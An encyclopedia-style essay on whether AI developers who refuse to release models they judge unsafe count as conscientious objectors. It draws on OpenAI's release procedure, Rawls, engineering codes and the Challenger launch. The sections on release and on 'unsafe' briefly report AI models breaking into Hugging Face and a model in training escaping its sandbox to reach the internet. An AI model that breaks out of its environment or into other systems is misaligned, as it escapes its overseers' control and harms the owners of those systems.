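# Conscientious objection by AI developers who refuse to ship systems they judge unsafe

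## What does it mean to refuse to ship an AI system?

AI developers conscientiously object when they refuse to release an AI system, or to help build one, because they judge it unsafe and believe that going ahead would be seriously wrong. The objector may be an engineer, a researcher or a whole company. In the software industry, "shipping" a product means releasing it. With AI systems the word covers more than a public launch, because a developer may give a new model first to its own staff and then to selected customers, and a dangerous model can do damage when either group uses it.

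The idea of conscientious objection comes from military conscription, where some governments wrote exemptions into law for men who would not kill. Britain's Military Service Act of 1916, which introduced conscription there, let a man apply to a local tribunal for exemption if he had a conscientious objection to combat. Medicine later borrowed the idea. When the British Parliament legalised abortion under certain conditions in 1967, it allowed doctors and nurses to decline to take part except in an emergency, and the US Congress passed a comparable protection in 1973. Conscientious objection in both settings can be defined as refusing to do something one is required or expected to do because one believes it would be seriously wrong, though philosophers have proposed narrower definitions. An AI engineer is more like the doctor than the conscript in that the engineer applied for the job and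 can leave it.

### From training to release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes enough of its release procedure for an outsider to follow a model through it. Astra, which the company was developing in the summer of 2026, is a convenient example. The procedure rests on a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve AI companies published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, an international meeting on AI safety. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses all twelve on 65 criteria and notes that lawmakers increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements.

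OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for Astra. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May, when the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. Details may therefore change, though the reviewing bodies were the same in November.

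OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that a model passes through. During research, staff train and test it in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The risk rises at internal deployment, before any customer uses the model, because employees can then let it reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

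The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds, "High" or "Critical". A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them, with no human help beyond a goal.

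In early August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was strengthening safeguards throughout training because of Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also stopped part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier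 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Some Astra training continued in environments that met the new standards. A strict reader of the framework might ask why development did not stop entirely. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had not yet classified the model as Critical. People use considerable discretion in applying these rules, and an employee can come to think that they have applied them wrongly.

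Before a release, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, receives the recommendation, decides whether to release the model and may accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. When a model launches, OpenAI also publishes details of its risk assessment, usually in a system card, a public safety report on what the company tested and found. The release may still be gradual, because one of OpenAI's listed safeguards is to widen access group by group while watching for abuse.

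### Where someone can refuse

Long before anyone discusses a launch, an engineer can decline to run the training, prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or connect the finished model to the company's code and messages. The engineer can decline any of these tasks and keep the job, if the employer allows it. This form of refusal is the closest to that of a nurse who won't assist at one kind of operation but works the rest of the shift. A manager can easily get around it by giving the task to a colleague.

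Declining to sign off means withholding a named person's or committee's approval, without which a release is not supposed to go ahead. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who thinks a model is unsafe can oppose recommending its release, but under the company's rules cannot veto it. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the leaders can decide without the group, which OpenAI states has no power to "filibuster". Strictly speaking, then, only the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate can withhold sign-off.

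The committee's view can still help an engineer on another team decide whether to refuse a task. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so the engineer doesn't have to rely on rumour.

A developer can also refuse to vouch for a model in its safety report. Readers outside the company depend heavily on this report, called the system card, so an author who thinks it makes a dangerous model look acceptable can withdraw from the drafting or ask the company to remove their name. Overseeing these reports can be a large job. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, wrote in an essay quoted at length by the newsletter thezvi that he had overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. Outside evaluators face a similar choice about lending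 their names. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave them access to internal models and systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

An employee who resigns withdraws all of their labor at once. They need nobody's agreement to do so, and a manager cannot respond by reassigning the task and keeping the worker. But someone who quits over one model also stops working on the safety of the next. It is also debatable whether resignation fits the working definition, because a person who has left no longer has the duty they were refusing to perform.

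Raising a concern is different from all of these. Any OpenAI employee may report a suspected breach of the framework through an internal channel and continue the work in the meantime.

A developer's refusal does not by itself keep a model from users, unless that developer is the chief executive. The company has to decide to withhold it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining that it sometimes needs more time to meet its safety standards. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its own release framework that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even when the framework does not require a pause (Anthropic, 2026).

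A company's refusal fits the definition less well than an engineer's because nobody has ordered the company to release anything. At most, it defies customers and investors who expected a product, and it may have commercial reasons for doing so.

### What "unsafe" covers

Some objectors fear that people will misuse a model to break into computer systems, build a biological weapon or manipulate an election. Others fear loss of control, which OpenAI describes as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Events in 2026 made the second fear more concrete. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited access to the internet, IT之家 reported. OpenAI disclosed the episode itself, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleged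 80 incidents showing "loss of control", according to ITPro.

Both dangers, misuse and loss of control, depend partly on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes this the centre of his case for building AI carefully. He argues that the chance of misuse depends on the safeguards and how the developer tests them, while the chance of losing control depends on how carefully people train the model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, refusing to release a system can be one of the safety measures, even for a developer who does not object to building such systems.

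"Unsafe" can also mean harmful to the people who use the product, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions or gives someone dangerous medical advice. Such harms can easily trouble an employee's conscience without reaching the company's threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A product that drives a handful of users to self-harm would fall below both. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms, and they may. But an engineer can reasonably think it seriously wrong to release something that will hurt a few people, even after the committee on catastrophic risks has found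 no reason to stop it.

### Shares that vest

Money complicates each of these choices, because AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over time. Suppose a company promises an engineer 4,800 shares over four years, with a quarter vesting after the first year and the rest in equal monthly portions. If the engineer resigns after ten months, they leave with no shares. After two years, they would keep 2,400 and give up the other 2,400. Terms differ between companies, but under any such schedule the cost of resigning depends heavily on the date.

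According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI, said he left two months before his equity would have vested. He told the reporter that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. Employees who hold shares, vested or not, get richer if the company does well, and a successful release helps it do well. A large holding therefore gives them a reason to keep quiet about a danger, and giving one up is at least some evidence that a person takes the danger seriously.

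Two questions remain. The first is whether a concept made for conscripts and doctors fits AI developers, who chose their work, can resign, and often object to risks their colleagues disagree about. The second is how an employer, a court or a member of the public could recognise a genuine case, since the same refusal might come from conscience, technical disagreement or a wish for better terms.

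## How does conscientious objection differ from civil disobedience, whistleblowing and quitting?

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to connect a new model to the company's internal systems, and the engineer believes this would be seriously wrong. The engineer could decline the task and carry on with other work. They could also block the entrance to the company's data centre, send the model's test results to a regulator, or resign. The same belief might motivate all four acts, but they differ in what the engineer withholds and whom the engineer is trying to reach. Philosophers drew most of these distinctions with citizens and governments in mind, so they need some adjusting to apply to a company.

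### Appealing to the public or refusing an order

*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives the best-known account of civil disobedience. It defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or a government policy. Protesters appeal to the sense of justice they share with the majority, and they accept the legal penalty, partly to show that they are sincere. They needn't break the law they object to. Someone protesting a harsh treason statute can trespass or break traffic rules instead of committing treason.

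Rawls defines conscientious refusal as noncompliance with a more or less direct order. His examples include the pacifist who won't serve in the army, the Jehovah's Witnesses who won't salute the flag, and the American writer Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay a tax because he believed paying would make him an agent of injustice. Such people may have no hope of persuading anybody and would rather the occasion never arose. Their reasons may be religious ones that most of the community rejects. Rawls admits that real cases often mix conscientious refusal with civil disobedience. Still, an engineer who declines a task is closer to conscientious refusal, while one who trespasses at a data centre to demand a new law is practising civil disobedience.

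Rawls makes civil disobedience harder to justify than refusal. He sets three conditions, which are presumptions with exceptions. The wrong should be a substantial and clear injustice, above all a denial of basic liberties. The protesters should already have made the normal political appeals in good faith, without success. And where many groups have equally good grounds to disobey, they may have to coordinate, because too much disobedience at once could undermine respect for the law and make it harder for any group to be heard.

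Protesters against AI risk would have trouble showing a clear injustice. Rawls thinks people should not normally use civil disobedience against tax laws, because judging whether a tax is just takes theory, statistics and "plain hunch", and because it is hard to convince others of one's good faith. A forecast that a model could escape its developers' control seems much more like a judgement about tax policy than like the visible denial of a vote. This is a stronger objection to civil disobedience, such as blocking a company's entrance, than to refusing to work on a system, since Rawls does not hold refusal to the same conditions. A soldier, for example, need not obey an inherently evil command while waiting for an appeal to higher authority, but must reasonably believe that the command plainly violates the moral law of war. How well founded an AI developer's belief must be is a separate question.

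Rawls also defends selective objection, which means objecting to a particular war, project or release rather than to the whole activity. He observes that governments have found it fairly easy to exempt pacifists, because someone who refuses all war poses little challenge to the state's authority. A citizen who refuses one war as unjust poses a greater challenge, and if enough others join in, the government may be unable to continue the war. Rawls counts this in favour of selective refusal. An engineer who is happy to build AI but won't help release a particular model is a selective objector, and an employer may likewise find them harder to tolerate than a colleague who avoids all military contracts. Nehushtan (2017), in *Civic Conscience, Selective Conscientious Objection and Lack of Choice*, rejects the category of selective objection and argues that a "civic conscience" makes it impossible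 to tell conscientious objection from civil disobedience. Employees who refuse for the public's sake do make the two harder to distinguish.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Authority of Law* (1979), distinguished civil disobedience from conscientious objection by motive. He defined civil disobedience as a politically motivated breach of law, meant to help change a law or policy or to protest against it. A conscientious objector, in his account, breaks the law because they believe morality forbids them to obey it. An engineer who thinks another month of testing would be wise, but that releasing the model now would be permissible, disagrees with the company but is not a conscientious objector in Raz's sense.

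### Must an objector speak up?

Raz thought that private objectors deserve limited protection from having to act against their convictions, out of respect for their dignity and autonomy. He did not extend this protection to civil disobedience, which he saw as partly strategic and as a challenge to decisions that belong to an elected legislature. Brownlee (2023) describes Raz's view and argues for the reverse in *Expert Report*, an opinion for a Canadian court hearing charges against two climate activists. She argues that people who disobey openly have the better claim to leniency because they are willing to be seen and to bear the risks. Private disobedience can be strategic too, since a person who breaks a rule in secret may be calculating how to avoid the consequences.

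Brownlee's argument rests on an account of conviction from her book *Conscience and Conviction* (2012). *False Convictions and True Conscience* (Delmas, 2015) lists the account's four conditions. Someone with a conscientious conviction that an act is wrong avoids the act as far as they can (consistency) and judges it wrong when other people do it (universality). They accept the risks of living by the conviction (non-evasion) and are willing to explain their reasons to others (dialogue). The conviction need not be correct, but it must meet minimal standards of coherence and evidence. Brownlee told Marshall, in *conscience and conviction*, that a person who disobeys privately or evasively raises doubt about their sincerity.

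An engineer who declines to prepare a version of a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests would fail the consistency condition if they did the same job next month for a bonus. They would fail universality if they thought it fine for a colleague to do it. The universality condition is awkward because many objectors would rather say that they can't do something themselves and leave their colleagues to decide. Delmas describes a similar case, an opponent of abortion who declines to judge women who have one. She also mentions Soviet dissidents, who risked the gulag if they spoke. It seems odd to deny that these people had convictions.

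Brownlee answers that the conditions depend on circumstances, so people may stay silent when speaking would burden them too much. Delmas replies that this defeats the conditions' purpose of making sincerity visible, because a person could meet them without ever saying anything. Harel, in *Conscience and Conviction*, a review of the book, objects that mature convictions often grow out of a confused private struggle that the person isn't yet ready to share.

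Delmas and Harel have the stronger argument here. A confidentiality agreement may stop an engineer from explaining a refusal in public, and a junior employee may move quietly to another project before working out exactly what troubles them, but neither is less conscientious as a result. It makes more sense to treat openness as evidence of a conviction than as part of its definition. Brownlee also suggests a simpler check for opportunism, which is whether the person benefits from the disobedience itself, as opposed to the cause. An engineer benefits from safe AI as everybody else does, but usually gains nothing by refusing a task.

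### Disclosing and leaving

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who can act on it. Conscientious objection means refusing to do particular work, and a person can do either without the other.

Scholars disagree about where whistleblowing belongs among forms of protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* lists leaks and government whistleblowing under "uncivil" disobedience, a loose group of principled acts that are covert, evasive, violent or offensive. But some of the scholars it cites, including Brownlee, count Edward Snowden as civilly disobedient. Snowden secretly copied and leaked classified files on US surveillance, then took public responsibility. Someone who reports a danger through a lawful channel isn't disobeying the law.

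The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the standard test of when an employee may go public. The test requires that the organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm. The employee must also have reported the threat to their immediate superior, concluded that the superior will do nothing effective, and then exhausted the other internal procedures, as course material from TU Delft explains. Ethics Sage's *when should you blow the whistle* takes the last step to mean going to the board if necessary. At OpenAI, the board has the power to reverse a release decision. De George thought whistleblowing became a duty only if the employee also had documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that disclosure would prevent the harm.

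Michael Davis, a philosopher who wrote on engineering ethics, noticed that this test excludes some of the most admired whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he discussed Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger and who testified about the decision after the shuttle broke apart and its seven astronauts died. His testimony could not save them. Davis instead based the duty to blow the whistle on complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others also bring about. On his account, employees must speak out if they joined a legitimate organisation voluntarily, learned through their work that it is doing serious moral wrong, and will contribute to that wrong unless they reveal it. Their beliefs about this must be justified and true.

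An objector's reasons often resemble the ones Davis gives. Someone who declines a task may want no part in a wrong, even without expecting to prevent it. De George's test works better than Davis's when a company releases a dangerous model that it honestly and carefully judged to be safe. Davis's test handles such a case badly because it is debatable whether the company has done anything morally wrong, even though the threat to the public is the same.

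Resigning raises different issues, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in his classic *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a declining organisation can leave it ("exit") or complain in the hope of improving it ("voice"). Managers pay more attention to a complaint when the person making it could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. An AI company could lose its most safety-minded staff this way and then meet less opposition to each release.

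Hirschman also pointed out that people cannot always escape the effects of an organisation's decisions by leaving it. An official who resigns over a foreign policy no longer helps make it but still lives with the results. A researcher who quits over a dangerous model is in the same position, and so has a reason to keep arguing from outside.

Conscientious objectors don't fit neatly into Hirschman's categories of exit and voice, because they may stay in the organisation and say very little while withholding some of their work. Resigning can still be the last step in a refusal. If a manager tells an engineer to do a task or leave, and the engineer leaves, they have refused the task and lost their job for it. An engineer who leaves out of general unease, with no particular task in dispute, has chosen exit. The timing of the resignation matters less than whether the person was refusing something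 they were expected to do.

### "They could simply leave"

Most people now use the term "conscientious objection" more broadly than Rawls and Raz did. Raz, and for the most part Rawls, had legal duties in mind, and a strict reader might exclude AI developers because no law compels anyone to ship a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the refusal of a rule or mandate as well as of a legal directive. Brownlee gave Marshall the example of a religious shop clerk who refuses to process the sale of alcohol, which is required by the clerk's employer rather than the state. An employer's instruction, backed by the threat of dismissal, is a requirement that a person can refuse on grounds of conscience.

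A more serious objection is that the engineer chose the job and can quit. A conscript who disobeys can go to prison, while an engineer who resigns has to look for other work, often with good prospects. An engineer who stays but declines work they agreed to do can seem to want the salary without the obligations.

Doctors choose their jobs too, and medical ethicists have debated this problem for decades. In *Conscientious Objection in Medicine* (2006), Julian Savulescu argued that people who are unwilling to provide legal, beneficial care because it conflicts with their values should not become doctors. He worried that patients would get different treatment depending on which doctor they saw. He also doubted that there was a principled way to decide which refusals hospitals should tolerate. If one doctor may refuse to perform abortions for religious reasons, another might refuse to treat patients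 over 70 because he believes they have already had their fair share of life. Savulescu would not tolerate a refusal that made care worse, less efficient or less fair.

Mark Wicclair, in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011), rejected both this view and the opposite view that doctors may refuse whatever they like. He argued that acting against one's core moral beliefs can damage one's moral integrity, a serious loss that hospitals should spare their staff where they reasonably can. But hospitals should accommodate a refusal only if the patient still gets timely care and information about the available options, the refusal doesn't place excessive burdens on colleagues or the hospital, and it doesn't rest on prejudice against a group of patients. Objectors can help by giving advance notice, so a manager has time to find someone else.

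Savulescu's argument is weaker for AI than for medicine. He was chiefly concerned about patients, who need care and can get much of it only from licensed professionals. Customers rarely suffer comparable harm from waiting another month for a new model. A critic could reply that delay would also lead to deaths if the model would speed up medical research. That is a fair objection to a company withholding a model for a long time, but a weaker one to a single engineer whose manager can reassign the task.

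It also matters what the employee agreed to. Medical students can find out which treatments the law allows patients to request, but an engineer who joined an AI company three years ago could not have known what its models would be able to do today. If the company had a safety framework, it had also publicly promised to withhold models without adequate safeguards. An engineer who won't help release a model in breach of that framework is asking the company to keep that promise. Savulescu's argument has more force when the company has followed its rules and the engineer still objects, because the engineer accepted the process and now rejects its result.

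The engineer's free choice to take the job also gives them a stronger reason to refuse. Davis made voluntary membership one of the conditions of complicity. Someone who applied for a job at an AI company and collects a large salary can't claim they were forced to take part as easily as a conscript can, and bears more responsibility for what they help to release. It would be strange if the same choice also took away their grounds for objecting. Even the US military lets volunteers apply for discharge as conscientious objectors if their beliefs have changed since they enlisted.

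The freedom to leave affects how much an employer owes the objector. A company can reasonably give other work to an engineer who declines one task in twenty. It has much less reason to keep paying someone who permanently refuses to do the main part of their job. Harel argues that public officials must often defer to decisions they think unjust, because a punishment that depended on a prison warden's personal views would no longer be the state's punishment. AI companies don't act in the state's name, so their claim to deference rests mostly on the employment contract. That contract matters, but people can have good moral reasons to break a contract.

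The objector's rights also have limits. Delmas thinks a pharmacist may decline to dispense an emergency contraceptive but may not keep the prescription and stop the woman from getting the drug elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer may decline to run the training but has no right to delete the model or lock colleagues out of it. Someone who does either is trying to prevent the release by force, and needs a much stronger justification than a wish not to take part.

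### Five acts compared

Strikers stop work together to press a demand and expect to return when the employer meets it. A strike is therefore a form of bargaining, even if the demand concerns safety. Some strikers may also be conscientious objectors, and one sign is that they would refuse to go back to the same work even for higher pay.

A reviewer whose job is to judge whether a release is safe breaks no rule by refusing to sign off. The refusal becomes conscientious objection if a superior orders the reviewer to approve the release anyway and the reviewer still refuses, believing that approval would be seriously wrong.

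| Act | What the person refuses | Whom they address | Do they break a rule? | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a task | One piece of work | The manager who assigned it | Usually an employer's instruction, seldom a law | A bad review, a transfer or dismissal |
| Refusing sign-off | Approval of a release | The executives or committee in charge of the decision | Not if the role includes the power to say no; yes if a superior has ordered approval | Loss of the role or of influence, while the release goes ahead |
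| Striking | Some or all work until the employer meets a demand | The employer, and often the public | Depends on the contract and on labour law | Pay, and sometimes the job |
| Leaking | Secrecy, though they may keep working | Journalists, officials or the public | Usually a confidentiality agreement, sometimes a law | Dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Resigning | All future work for the employer | The employer, and the public if they explain why | No, if they give the notice their contract requires | Salary, unvested shares and any say over the next release |

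## Is a refusal on safety grounds a matter of conscience or of professional judgement?

A refusal can rest on a moral conviction that the work is wrong, a factual judgement that the system is unsafe, or a professional duty. A pacifist who won't design a missile thinks that killing is wrong, and better test results would not change her mind. An engineer who won't approve a valve because he expects it to burst will approve it if a colleague shows him that he misread the data. An inspector might be willing to take a chance on the valve personally, and still reject it because the profession requires its members to put public safety first.

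An employer can satisfy a pacifist who objects to weapons work by moving her to a civilian project. Moving an engineer who thinks a valve is unsafe doesn't fix the valve, and he will probably feel that the company has ignored him. Many people who object to releasing an AI system are in the engineer's position, because they fear the system will harm the public and transferring them would not prevent that.

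### Disagreeing about the odds and about the limit

The valve engineer also relies on a moral premise, that nobody should install a valve that is likely to kill people. His colleagues all accept that premise, so they argue only about whether this valve is likely to do so. But AI developers often disagree about both how likely a disaster is and how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could, at worst, help someone kill 5,000 people. Ana puts the chance of this at 1 in 100 and Ben puts it at 1 in 10,000. Both would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, so Ana refuses to help with the release and Ben doesn't. A better test of the model might resolve their disagreement by bringing their estimates closer. Carla and Dev both estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000, or five expected deaths. Carla thinks the company may run that risk because the model would speed up medical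 research, but Dev thinks no company may impose it on people who never agreed to it. Better tests might not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree on the size of the risk.

Real disputes involve both conscience and professional judgement. Developers have no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate how often they happen, so their risk estimates rest partly on judgement, and a person who especially dreads an outcome may also overestimate its likelihood. "This model is unsafe" combines a claim about the size of the risk with a claim that the risk is too high. Engineers have expertise on the size of the risk, but no special authority over how much of it other people should bear.

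Dev and Ana could both be conscientious objectors. Unlike the pacifist's conviction, Ana's would lapse if the estimated risk fell, but it is no less sincere.

### What the codes require

Professional codes support refusal as a matter of professional judgement more firmly than as a matter of conscience. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, members must avoid harm and report signs of risk in a system. If the organisation's leaders do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary. Members must also evaluate risks thoroughly, with extraordinary care for machine learning systems. Under the code of the IEEE, a society of electrical and computer engineers, members undertake to hold the public's safety, health and welfare paramount and to disclose dangers promptly. Neither code contains a general duty to refuse work. An older code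 for software engineers, which the ACM wrote jointly with the IEEE's Computer Society, comes closer, because it requires them to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe.

American engineering societies asked only for "due regard" or "proper regard" for the public until the mid-1970s, when they revised their codes to put public safety first, according to the encyclopedia entry *Engineering Ethics*. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers in the United States, has the same rule and also requires engineers to be "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers. Under the code, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

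NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the code to short case studies. In Case 82-5, an engineer at a defence contractor kept telling his managers that a subcontractor's plans would cause excessive cost and delay. They put a critical memo in his file and then placed him on probation. The board decided that he had an ethical right, but not a duty, to continue his campaign. He would have had a duty to withdraw and report the matter only if the public had been in danger.

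Case 06-8 concerned an engineer called up from the Army Reserve who wondered whether his professional obligations still applied. The board thought they did. It called following one's conscience, including a conscience informed by the engineering code, "a fundamental human right" that neither civil nor military authority can take away. However, it accepted that military law would govern what he did in practice, since he could raise concerns with his superiors but generally could not resign or go to an outside body.

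The board has since applied this idea to civilian employees. In NSPE's *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment* (Case 25-1), an engineer was designing equipment that would protect soldiers loading munitions and make the weapons more effective. The engineer offered to finish the project but refused to work on munitions afterwards. The board relied on Case 06-8 and found this ethical, but the engineer would probably have to resign if the firm could not offer other work.

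In Case 22-10, a junior engineer refused to design a conventional irrigation system for a golf course in a dry region because it would waste water. NSPE's board called his refusal permissible "but extreme", and thought he would have done more good by offering the client greener designs. It also wrote that he must complete the task if the client rejected those designs, which is hard to reconcile with permitting him to refuse.

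Under these rulings, engineers may act on their personal convictions if they accept the consequences, and must act when the public is in danger. An AI engineer who merely dislikes a lawful product is in the same position as the junior engineer with the golf course. One who thinks a model could kill people has a duty to speak up, at least under NSPE's rules. The rulings help less when the engineer and the company disagree about whether the model is dangerous at all.

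### Florman's case for setting conscience aside

Samuel Florman, an American engineer and essayist, worried about engineers who let their own moral views decide which projects went ahead. In "Moral Blueprints" (Harper's magazine, 1978), he reasoned that if everyone is entitled to medical care and legal representation, then every legitimate business, government agency and citizens' group should be able to get expert engineering advice. Engineers would therefore sometimes work for causes they did not believe in.

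Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Moral Conflicts and Full and Honest Disclosure* (2015) presents professional service as a strict duty. A surgeon who finds his worst enemy on the operating table must still save him, and by analogy a pacifist engineer may have to work on a weapon that society has approved through its political process. Florman's own wording was milder: engineers would do such work "within the limits of conscience". In a later passage, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *An Engineer Extols Virtues of a Humanistic Outlook*, he wrote that, of course, engineers should follow their conscience and must also subordinate their personal views to organisational efficiency and democratic order. The passage leaves open what they should do when the two conflict.

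Florman is persuasive about engineers who would impose their private politics on everyone else. He also makes a good point in *Sampler*, a selection from his books, that engineers would have an easier job if the public demanded safety whatever the cost, but it doesn't. Dev cannot simply assume that other people share his limit on risk.

One reply suggested by the codes is to separate an engineer's opinion of a project from a danger to the public. An engineer who disapproves of gambling can design a casino, but should not approve a casino roof that is going to collapse. Setting aside a safety concern would break the rule that public safety comes first. NSPE's board goes further and lets engineers keep their personal objections, as it did with the munitions engineer.

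The comparison with the surgeon has the same weakness as Savulescu's argument about doctors, because a company can usually find another engineer. Executives, not voters or legislators, approve most AI releases, so an engineer who refuses to help with one is hardly defying the democratic order. Florman would have a stronger case if a government had authorised the model after a public debate.

Conscience can also be a reason to take part. Nathaniel Borenstein, a pacifist and computer scientist, had turned down military work for years. He changed his mind when he heard of a plan to train staff on the same computers that controlled nuclear missiles, with little more than the word "SIMULATION" on the screen to distinguish an exercise from a launch. He feared an accidental nuclear war, and his pacifism led him to agree to attend a workshop on the project.

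### McDonald and the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, Allan McDonald was at Kennedy Space Center in Florida representing Morton Thiokol, where he directed work on the shuttle's solid rocket motors. A colleague in Utah phoned to say that the company's engineers there were worried about the cold. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), and cold stiffened the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints, so they might not seal in time to hold back the hot gas. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) that he had asked for Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to be involved because this should be an engineering decision, not a management one.

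That evening, in a conference call with NASA, Lund recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. On that flight, a year earlier, soot had blown past the first seal in some joints. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy objected that the limit might delay the flight until April. NASA's managers had some reason to doubt the evidence, since soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer whose later testimony Davis discussed, answered that the colder flight had left much more soot. When the managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

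Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for five minutes but stayed off for half an hour. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went on arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the executives decided to recommend launching. Lund later explained that NASA normally made the company prove that its rockets were ready to fly, but that night he had found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't.

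NASA asked for a signed copy of the new recommendation. McDonald, as the company's senior official at the launch site, assumed he would have to sign it and said he wouldn't. His supervisor, Joseph Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the booster programme, signed it in Utah and faxed it. McDonald still told the NASA managers that he would cancel the launch because of the cold seals, the ice on the launch pad, and a storm at sea that had endangered the booster recovery ships. He also said he would not want to be the person explaining the decision to a board of inquiry. Challenger launched the next morning and broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

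McDonald's reasons that night are not entirely clear. He testified a month later that press reports were wrong to say his supervisor had overruled him. He said he had chosen not to sign because the recommendation should come from the engineers who had the data and understood the problem best. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. Thirty years later, McDonald told a reporter, "I just thought we were taking risks we shouldn't be taking." LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald* adds that he believed signing would endanger the astronauts and that refusing could end his career.

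McDonald's testimony, given under oath soon after the event, is probably the better guide to his reasons. It makes his refusal sound like a matter of professional procedure, but he kept trying to prevent the launch after Kilminster had signed, when someone who cared only about procedure could have stopped. Boisjoly was just as worried about the seals. He argued for his technical judgement as hard as he could and left the meeting feeling defeated, but he told the commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer's view and then decide. McDonald went further than arguing and refused to put his name to the decision.

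### Parnas and the missile-defence panel

In May 1985, the Pentagon office in charge of President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile-defence programme invited the computer scientist David Parnas to join an advisory panel on its computing, at $1,000 a day. Parnas had advised the US military for years and had helped rewrite a fighter jet's software. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the system.

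Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a traditional machine, a small change in the input usually produces a small change in the output, so engineers can analyse it mathematically and rule out surprises. In a large program, a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and there are an enormous number of separate states, so the program can work in every state that anyone has tried and still fail in another.

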